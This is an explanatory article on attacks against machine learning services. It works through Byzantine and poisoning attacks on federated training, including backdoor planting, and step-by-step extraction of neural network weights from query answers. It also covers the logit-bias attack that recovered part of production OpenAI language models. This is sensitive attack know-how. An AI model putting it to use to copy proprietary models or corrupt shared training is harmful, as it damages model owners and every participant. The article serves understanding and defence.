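# Model extraction and Byzantine attacks on machine learning services

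## What are model extraction and Byzantine attacks?

In model extraction, an attacker queries a finished machine learning model that its owner offers to customers and uses the answers to reconstruct the model's parameters or behaviour. In a Byzantine attack, one or more participants in a shared training run send false updates that make everyone's model worse. Both attacks use channels that the owner cannot simply close, because a service has to accept queries and shared training has to accept updates.

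### Training and the gradient step

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear operations. The numbers that govern these operations are its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers train the network by searching for good parameter values. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs on known examples are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so a gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Developers repeat this step many times.

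The gradient from a single example is a noisy guide, so developers take the mean over many:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Each g is one update, a list with one entry for each parameter. For example, if a parameter is 5, the step size is 0.1 and the three updates to that parameter are 1, 2 and 3, then the mean is 2 and the new value is 5 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8.

The terms in that mean don't depend on each other, so different machines can compute them at the same time. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central server sends the current parameters to n workers and each worker returns its estimate of the gradient. The server combines the n estimates into one, using a function called the aggregation rule, and then updates the parameters. The standard rule is plain averaging,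 but the server could use any other function of the n estimates.

### Federated learning

The workers need not belong to the server's owner. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. Everything people type on their phones would help train a better keyboard, but it includes passwords and private messages, so there are good reasons not to collect it. In their scheme, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the phones each round. Each phone trains the model on its own data, often for several steps, and sends back the result. The server then averages the results, weighting each phone in proportion to its number of examples.

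*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes "cross-device" from "cross-silo" federated learning, and gives Apple's QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice classifier as early examples of the cross-device kind. Cross-device training can involve millions of phones, whereas cross-silo training usually involves no more than a hundred or so organisations or companies (Huang, Huang and Liu, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, 2022).

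Leaving the data with the clients protects privacy but makes cheating harder to spot, because the server cannot recompute an update from data it does not hold. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, so it cannot inspect individual ones. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but placed the problem outside the scope of their paper.

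### The Byzantine participant

Suppose that f of the n participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may send any update and may collude. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that these participants have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the updates that the honest participants send. An ordinary phone in a federated system has access to little beyond its own data and the current model, which it receives each round. Theorists assume the stronger attacker because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against every weaker one.

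Such an attacker may want to ruin the model by pushing its parameters away from any good values until training fails, which anyone who tests the model can detect. It may instead want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, in which case it has good reason to leave the model's ordinary performance intact. The attacker may have little trouble controlling enough participants, since under plain averaging a single Byzantine participant can set the mean to any value, and one actor can control many participants at once (so-called Sybil identities).

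The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper about computers that must keep working when some of their components fail. In the problem, an army is camped around an enemy city. Its generals can communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, but some of them may be traitors.

In the basic form of the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave. With three generals, one of them a traitor, no method works, including majority voting. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Lieutenant 2, a traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat, Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because his commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor instead, he can send "attack" to Lieutenant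 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2, who truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to any number of generals, showing that coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals in all. Signing the messages with unforgeable signatures removes this limit.

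The traitors in the story stand for faulty components, and the key assumption is that they "may do anything they wish". A component that fails by going silent is fairly easy to handle. One that sends different values to different neighbours is much harder, and a system designed only for silent failures has no protection against it. Arbitrary behaviour is the worst case because it includes every other kind of failure. The assumption therefore covers both a processor that malfunctions at random and a working one controlled by somebody trying to disrupt the system, and the 1982 paper discusses both. In machine learning, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes of Byzantine failure, alongside deliberate attack.

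Protection this broad requires many messages. To agree on one order, the generals' algorithms send up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) messages, or 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. Lamport and colleagues saw no way to reduce this number except by assuming something about how components fail, and they thought such assumptions unacceptable where a system needs extremely high reliability.

Shared training with a central server is easier in one respect. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and sends every participant the same parameters, so the participants don't need to agree among themselves. The server only has to find a point near the honest updates, which requires an honest majority. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states that no aggregation rule can be robust under its definition unless fewer than half of the participants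 are Byzantine (n > 2f). If half of the updates cluster around one point and half around another, the server cannot tell from the updates which half is honest. A rule's breakdown point is the share of Byzantine participants beyond which it guarantees nothing, and by this result no rule can have a breakdown point above one half.

The same theory applies somewhat beyond shared training. Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that false updates are equivalent to data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples and an honest machine computes the harmful update from them.

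### Service through a query interface

After training a model, the owner may keep its weights private and sell access to it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the models and customers usually pay per query. Customers send inputs and receive outputs through a query interface, or API, without access to the weights. The extraction attacker is one of these customers, who chooses the inputs and may or may not know what type of model produces the outputs.

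How much each answer reveals about the model depends on its form. Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, foxes and lorries. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as 4 for cat, 2 for fox and −1 for lorry. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. This step loses some information, because adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. The interface may return the logits, the probabilities or only the winning label, "cat". The label alone doesn't show how probable "cat" was or that "fox" came second.

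A language model does the same calculation for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, and repeats the process. A customer who receives only text therefore gets something like one label per step. Some models also write intermediate text before the final answer, called a reasoning trace, which providers often hide.

Giving less information in each answer slows model extraction but doesn't prevent it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) attacked several kinds of small model with and without access to the predicted probabilities. Using labels alone, they still built copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some of these attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

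### Distillation

The usual way to build a copy is distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Developers invented it for their own use, typically to get a small model that is cheap to run and performs almost as well as a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, explained why a student learns more from the teacher's probabilities than from correct labels. Given a picture of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a low probability to "garbage truck", but a far lower one to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain much of what the teacher has learned about how things resemble each other. To make the small probabilities larger, Hinton and colleagues divided all logits by a "temperature" above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution.

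"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a test on handwritten digits in which a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained on the labels in the ordinary way, made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although they had chosen the size of the correction using the test set.

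A developer distilling its own model can read the logits and set the temperature, while a customer has to work with whatever the interface returns. The procedure is otherwise much the same. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three phases for language models: writing prompts that draw out the abilities to be copied, recording the answers, and training a student model on the pairs. Distillation without permission from the teacher model's owner is called adversarial distillation, and it is the method at issue in the large copying campaigns reported in 2026.

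### Three grades of copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts several meanings of "copy" by how closely the copy has to match the original.

- An accurate copy does the task well. The measure is agreement with the truth, and the original's mistakes are of no interest.
- A faithful copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree, so it depends on which inputs one tests.
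- A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

Accuracy and fidelity measure different things whenever the original model makes mistakes. If the original labels 90 of 100 images correctly, a copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity.

Recovering the exact weights is a stricter goal still, but it is impossible from the model's answers alone. In the common type of network that Jagielski and colleagues consider, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. So does reordering the neurons. Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and queries can at most reveal which family of equivalent networks the original belongs to.

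The grade of copy an attacker needs depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without the cost of developing one, or wants to stop paying for each query, and an accurate copy will do. Reconnaissance prepares another attack. For example, a spammer can test messages on a private copy of a spam filter, where nobody is watching and the spammer can inspect every internal value, and then send the ones that work. This requires fidelity, because a copy that corrects the filter's mistakes would block messages that the real filter lets through. Tramèr and colleagues add that a copy can help an attacker infer private facts about the training data.

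### Access, cost and harm

Extraction can be very cheap when the model is simple. Tramèr and colleagues needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's lowest rates at the time, 4,013 queries cost between $0.40 and $20, depending on the subscription. These models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are tiny compared with a language model, and anyone copying a language model also has to pay to train the copy. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, nevertheless rates the difficulty "Low-Moderate" and the consequences "High". Both ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the difficulty rating assumes a service without safeguards such as query limits.

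A Byzantine attacker's main difficulty is joining the system. One hospital in a group of a hundred makes up 1% of the participants, but it is identifiable and has a contract to lose. In a system with a million phones, the same share requires 10,000 devices, real or simulated, and whoever runs them may well be anonymous.

The two attacks also harm different people. Extraction leaves the original model unchanged and its customers notice nothing, while a successful Byzantine attack changes the model that every participant receives.

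| | Model extraction | Byzantine attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A customer's: sends chosen inputs and receives labels, probabilities or text | A participant's: receives the current model each round and sends any update |
| Cost to the attacker | Query fees, plus the training of the copy; at BigML's lowest rates in 2016, between $0.40 and $20 in fees for a small model that took 4,013 queries | Admission to the training run, by one organisation or by many devices or Sybil identities |
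| Harm | Lost revenue and exclusivity for the owner; a private copy on which to prepare further attacks | A ruined model, or a backdoor in the model that all participants share |

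## Can a model's exact parameters be computed from its answers?

A small model's exact parameters can be computed from its answers, apart from reordering and rescaling of neurons that no query can detect. The attacker treats each answer as an equation with the parameters as unknowns and solves for them, whereas distillation trains a copy on the answers. This works almost perfectly on the simplest models that cloud services have sold. Researchers have extended it to neural networks with about 100,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has.

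### Solving equations

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models on offer, multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and converts the total t into a probability p with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). An attacker who receives p can recover the total, because t = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the weights and b. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that d + 1 queries are therefore enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns, provided that no equation can be derived from the others.

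Suppose a model has two inputs, the secret weights 2 and −1, and the secret bias 0.5. The attacker sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Total t |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

With both inputs at zero, the total is the bias, so b = 0.5. The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the second is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The attacker now has the whole model and can compute further predictions without paying for them.

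In local tests on two-class models of this kind, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, not on how much data the owner used to train the model.

The attack on Amazon's service was nearly as simple. A model that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes has a weight for each pixel and a constant for each class, so with 64-pixel images it has 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 parameters. The equations are no longer linear, but a standard optimisation routine solves them. The researchers used 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. By default, Amazon also sorted numerical inputs into bins before applying the weights, and it didn't disclose the bin boundaries. The researchers found them by varying one input until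 the output jumped. Extracting an income-prediction model with binned inputs took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost fifteen cents.

BigML let its users sell access to decision trees, which need a different extraction method because there is no equation to solve. A tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether the amount is above 5,000, until it reaches an end point, or leaf. BigML returned a confidence value with every answer, and this value usually differed from leaf to leaf, so attackers could use it to tell leaves apart. By changing one input at a time and noting when the confidence value changed, Tramèr and colleagues could work out each test and its threshold. BigML also accepted queries with some inputs left blank. The tree then stopped at the first test that needed a missing input and returned the value there, which let the attackers map the tree from the top down.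 Extracting a tree with 26 leaves, trained on German credit data, took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies.

A partial solution can be useful too. One face-recognition model had 412,160 unknown parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues sent it a tenth as many queries. Their copy's probabilities were off by roughly one part in a thousand, which was accurate enough to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original model directly would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

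Neural networks were harder. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, the optimisation could settle on a wrong solution that nearly fitted the answers. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.99% of random inputs. Jagielski and colleagues argue that fitting a copy to a model's answers can't be expected to close the remaining gap. To get the exact parameters, the attacker has to use the network's internal structure.

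### Kinks in a ReLU network

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1994 proof by Charles Fefferman that, for one classic type of network, complete knowledge of the outputs determines the architecture and the weights, up to trivial changes. But it also cites a result by Blum and Rivest that, given a fixed list of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some network of three neurons could have produced it is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows an efficient general method, and most computer scientists doubt there is one. An attacker who can choose the inputs probably doesn't face this difficulty.

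Codebreakers who can feed messages of their own into a cipher choose them to find its key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argue that model extraction is the same problem, with the weights as the key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that resist such attacks. Since the designers of neural networks have never tried to do the same, it would be surprising if networks resisted them.

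The attack depends on the ReLU, a very common type of neuron. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it isn't. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function of its input. A graph of the output along any line through the input space is therefore made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink is a point where a particular neuron switches.

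Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 4)

The attacker knows there are two neurons but none of the numbers, and proceeds as follows.

1. **Find a kink.** Keep x₂ at 0 and compare x₁ = 0 with x₁ = 1. At the first point the output is 4 and rises by 1 per unit, and at the second it is 8 and rises by 7 per unit. The two straight lines cross at x₁ = 0.5, at a height of 4.5. A query at that point returns 4.5, so there is one kink and it is here. Any other value would mean that several neurons switched in between, and the attacker would halve the interval and try again.
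2. **Measure the slopes on both sides.** Just to the left of the kink, the slopes in the directions x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 1. Just to the right they are 7 and −2. The difference is (6, −3). The other neuron contributes equally on both sides, so it cancels out.
3. **Take the ratio.** Dividing by the first entry gives (1, −0.5), which is the correct ratio of the weights 2 and −1. The attacker doesn't learn the overall scale and doesn't need it, because the next layer can compensate. The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, so on this scale its bias must be −0.5.
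4. **Find the sign.** The mirror-image neuron, with weights −2 and 1 and bias 1, would switch off exactly where the real one switches on and would produce the same kink. To tell them apart, the attacker first finds the other neuron's weights in the same way, and then looks for a step that leaves its sum unchanged, such as (⅓, −⅓). A step forward from the kink raises the output from 4.5 to 7.5, while a step back leaves it at 4.5. The neuron is on in the forward direction, which settles the sign.
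5. **Peel off the layer.** Once both neurons are known, the attacker can calculate what they send to the next layer for any input, and treats the rest of the network as a new, smaller target.

Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical version, for networks with one hidden layer. Their attack needed answers in double precision, about 16 significant digits, because it computes slopes by subtracting nearly equal numbers. Carlini and colleagues later compared it with their own method on a handwritten-digit network with 100,480 parameters. The older attack took about 1.2 million queries and got at least one weight wrong by 0.29. The newer one took 3 million queries and less than an hour, and its largest error in any weight was about one part in a billion.

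### Deeper layers

When a network has several hidden layers, the kinks from all of them are mixed together. Carlini and colleagues pick out the first-layer kinks by running the first-layer procedure on every kink. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while kinks from deeper layers give ratios that look random and never repeat. With enough kinks, every first-layer neuron appears at least twice.

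After recovering the first layer, the attacker can't set the second layer's inputs one at a time, because they are the outputs of first-layer neurons that all respond to the same image. On average, half of those neurons are off for any given image. A weight attached to a neuron that is off has no effect on the output, so each kink reveals only some of a second-layer neuron's weights. The attacker collects these partial lists from many kinks and joins the ones whose overlapping weights match up to a constant factor.

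Errors grow from layer to layer. In early trials, the ratios in the first layer were accurate to about one part in a million and those in the second to one part in ten thousand, and this loss of accuracy could make the third layer impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues used the approximate weights to predict where further kinks should be, searched nearby for the true kinks, and recalculated the weights from those. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

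Their results for networks of different shapes were as follows. Each shape lists, in order, the number of inputs, the widths of the hidden layers, and the number of outputs.

| Shape | Parameters | Queries | Largest possible error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
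| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The last column is an upper limit that Carlini and colleagues calculated from the remaining errors in the weights. They calculated it because nobody can test every input, and Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even when the weights of both are known. Carlini and colleagues also compared the outputs on a billion random inputs and found errors smaller than the limit.

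These are very accurate copies of very small networks. The networks have at most three hidden layers, with at most 20 neurons in each layer after the first. The obstacle to extracting larger networks was determining each neuron's sign.

### The missing signs

The trick in step 4 requires a change to the input that alters one neuron's value without affecting the rest of its layer. Such a change usually exists only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before, and most networks of practical interest don't have that shape. For those networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. For each combination, they calculated the layer's output at many points where the same neuron in the next layer switches, then checked whether any single set of weights made that neuron's sum zero at all of them. This takes few additional queries but a great deal of computation. A layer of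 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the guessing with a method they call neuron wiggling, whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The attacker starts at one of the target neuron's kinks and changes the input slightly in the direction that moves that neuron's sum the most, then makes the opposite change. The neuron is on and passes the change along on only one side of the kink, so the output should move more on that side.

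The other neurons in the layer also respond a little. If their combined effect on the output opposes the target neuron's and is more than half as large, the attacker gets the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues repeated the test at 200 kinks for each neuron and took a majority vote, which required 600 queries per neuron, plus those needed to find the kinks.

They tested the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, trained on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Every layer blocks some of the signal, but the attacker kept enough control over the deeper layers for the votes to work. Small changes to the photograph could move the output of the first hidden layer in only about 127 independent directions, out of a possible 256. That number fell to about 68 by the fourth layer and then levelled off.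 The majority vote gave the wrong sign for 3 of the 1,280 neurons in the five middle layers, and those three votes were close enough to mark the neurons for further testing. Faster algebraic methods recovered every sign in the first two layers and the last.

The paper's abstract gives the time as 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. The researchers projected this figure from a measured average of 234 seconds per neuron, assuming the machine would handle a whole layer at once. More importantly, the CIFAR10 experiment started from the correct ratios of every neuron's weights and recovered only the signs. The theory combines both steps into a complete attack, but the experiment didn't fully extract the network's 1.25 million parameters. The network also classified only 52% of test images correctly, while the best model the paper cites reached 99.5%.

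### Labels alone

All these attacks use the model's numerical scores. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that returning only the winning label would "easily break" their attack, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues still listed extraction from labels alone as an open problem. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first solution.

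An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes but can find where the label changes. To do this, the attacker takes a picture labelled "cat" and another labelled "lorry" and repeatedly halves the distance between them. In a ReLU network, the points where the label changes form a surface made of flat pieces. The surface bends where it meets the switching point of a neuron, and researchers call a point on such a bend a dual point. The attacker measures the tilt of the flat piece on each side of the bend.

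The change in tilt depends on the neuron's weights, but a single bend doesn't determine them. For a first-layer neuron, the weights form a vector in the input space. The directions perpendicular to the two flat pieces at a bend span a plane that must contain this vector. A second bend caused by the same neuron gives a second plane, and the two planes usually meet in a single line, which gives the weights up to scale and sign.

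Chen and colleagues attacked networks with up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. The parameter count may overstate the difficulty, because a single neuron connected to a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph already has 3,072 weights. The difficulty depends more on the number and arrangement of the neurons.

Later that year, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) presented an attack designed to keep both the number of queries and the computation time polynomial. On a CIFAR10 network, it found the correct sign of every neuron, though 13 neurons in the second and third layers had uncertain votes at first and needed another run. This experiment also skipped a stage, since it took as given the dual points and the tilts around them, which an actual attacker would have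 to find by querying.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop the extraction, because it has hardly any dual points to find and the attacker can't peel off an incomplete layer. The difficulty grows exponentially with depth, so the attack doesn't run in polynomial time on some deep networks. They proposed cross-layer extraction, which instead gets the missing weights from the switching points of neurons in the next layer.

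The attacker has to work out which dual points belong to the same neuron, and this sorting was very slow in the 2024 method. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes faster tests that speed up the extraction by several orders of magnitude, and applies them to LeNet-5, a small, old image network that isn't fully connected.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete label-only extraction of networks with four and six hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide, trained on pictures of digits and clothes. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. These networks are deeper than those extracted in 2020, and the attack got far less information from each answer. But the test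 inputs were random noise, so the 98% figure doesn't directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes. High agreement is also easier to reach if a network gives most noise the same label.

### Other kinds of network

The early attacks made assumptions that a real service may not satisfy, and recent work has been removing them one at a time. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and their widths). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) drops that assumption, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. Attacks on fully connected networks could in principle extend to convolutional ones, because a convolutional layer is a fully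 connected layer in which many weights are equal or zero.

Other researchers have tried to get more information from each answer. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses all the scores a network returns, rather than just one, to recover the ratios of a neuron's weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines calculating parameters with training a student model.

Carlini and colleagues considered only one of their assumptions fundamental, that the network uses ReLUs. Their method relies on kinks in the function, which variants made of straight pieces also have but smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not. Researchers may be overcoming this limit too. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented a paper on extracting deep networks with "non-linear activations".

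### What still blocks the method

Depth remains a problem even when the attacker sees full scores, because rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. 64-bit arithmetic was enough to recover the signs for the eight-layer CIFAR10 network, but Canales-Martínez and colleagues expect considerably deeper networks to need higher precision. The attacker doesn't control the precision of the answers, and a provider can round the scores or withhold them.

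The number of queries is another obstacle. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, extraction took about 24 to more than 300 queries per parameter. At the lowest rate, a model with a billion parameters would take about 24 billion queries. This is a crude extrapolation, since nobody has shown that the rate holds at that size, but it gives an idea of how far these attacks are from being practical on large models.

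Jagielski and colleagues proved that extracting certain networks with only two layers takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width, whatever technique the attacker uses. Such a network returns zero for all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the attacker can find the others only by luck. With ordinary 8-bit pixels as inputs, a network 30 neurons wide can require around 10²⁴ queries. Networks trained for useful tasks are unlikely to look like this, so the theorem shows that no attack using a practical number of queries can be guaranteed to work on every network, but it probably does little to protect any particular one.

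Language models differ from all these targets in architecture as well as size. They are transformers, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed among the unsolved cases. Their text input creates a more basic difficulty. Every attack on ReLU networks changes the input by tiny amounts and measures how the output changes, but a customer can't move a word a millionth of the way towards another word, so there are no slopes to measure. The main exception is a language model's last layer, which is a linear calculation and can be attacked without using kinks.

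## What does a commercial language model's interface reveal about its weights?

Until March 2024, the interfaces of some OpenAI and Google models let a customer work out the model's width and the weights of its last layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. That layer is a small part of the model, and nobody has found a way to extend the attack to the layers beneath it. Providers have since restricted their interfaces, which makes even the width expensive to estimate.

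### The rank argument

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The smallest version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The model computes all 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

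Suppose an attacker sends three prompts to a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). For every prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second.

| Hidden vector (secret) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| (1, −2) | 1, −2, −1, 3 |

The third answer is the first minus the second, and every further answer will also be a combination of those two. The rank of a table is the number of its rows that are independent in this sense. Here the rank is two, however many prompts the attacker sends, so the attacker learns the width without seeing a hidden vector.

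On a real model, the attacker needs more prompts than the width and has to allow for rounding errors, which stop any answer from being an exact combination of the others. Singular value decomposition sorts the independent directions in the answers by size, and the sizes drop sharply once only rounding errors are left. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 directions. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models with up to 65 billion parameters and got the width right to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

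The same answers reveal W, up to an unknown transformation. If the attacker writes the first two answers side by side as columns, the rows for the four tokens are (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). As in W, the third row is the sum of the first two and the fourth is their difference, but the rows themselves are different from W's. In general, the attacker obtains WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix. Further queries don't determine G, because a model with last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would give the same answers.

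### From log probabilities to logits

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned all the logits. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities (the logarithms of the softmax probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting also let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens before the softmax. Customers used this, for example, to block unwanted words or restrict the model to a few permitted answers.

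An attacker can use logit bias to push any token into the top five. Suppose "the" has a logit of 10 and "zebra" has a logit of 3. The attacker adds 20 to "zebra", and the interface returns a log probability of about 0 for "zebra" and −13 for "the". Subtracting the added 20 from the difference of 13 gives −7, so the logit of "zebra" is 7 below that of "the". Each query can compare four tokens with "the", and the attacker repeats the query with new tokens until the whole vocabulary is covered.

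An attacker can still recover logits when the log probabilities are hidden, as long as the interface allows logit bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the smallest bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the top token's. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log probabilities were visible.

OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five models, with the following results.

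| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The paper's text says the full extraction worked on all five models, but according to its results table, the researchers ran it only on ada and babbage, to keep the other models' weights secure. After they corrected for G, the typical error in a weight was below 0.001.

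### One layer out of many

The last layer of the smallest LLaMA has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the model's 7 billion parameters. The share falls to 0.4% in the 65-billion-parameter version. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, although its width is a clue to the model's total size, which providers often keep secret.

The rank argument works because the last layer is linear. An attacker who has WG can calculate the hidden vector behind any answer, in coordinates distorted by G. But the earlier layers contain non-linear steps, and their outputs span all the available dimensions, so there is no second drop in rank to find. A blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) says that a single non-linearity breaks the attack and that it probably can't be extended to the whole model. The 2025 survey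 of attacks on language models by Zhao and colleagues also describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters.

### What providers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's models had never been vulnerable, because Anthropic didn't offer logit bias.

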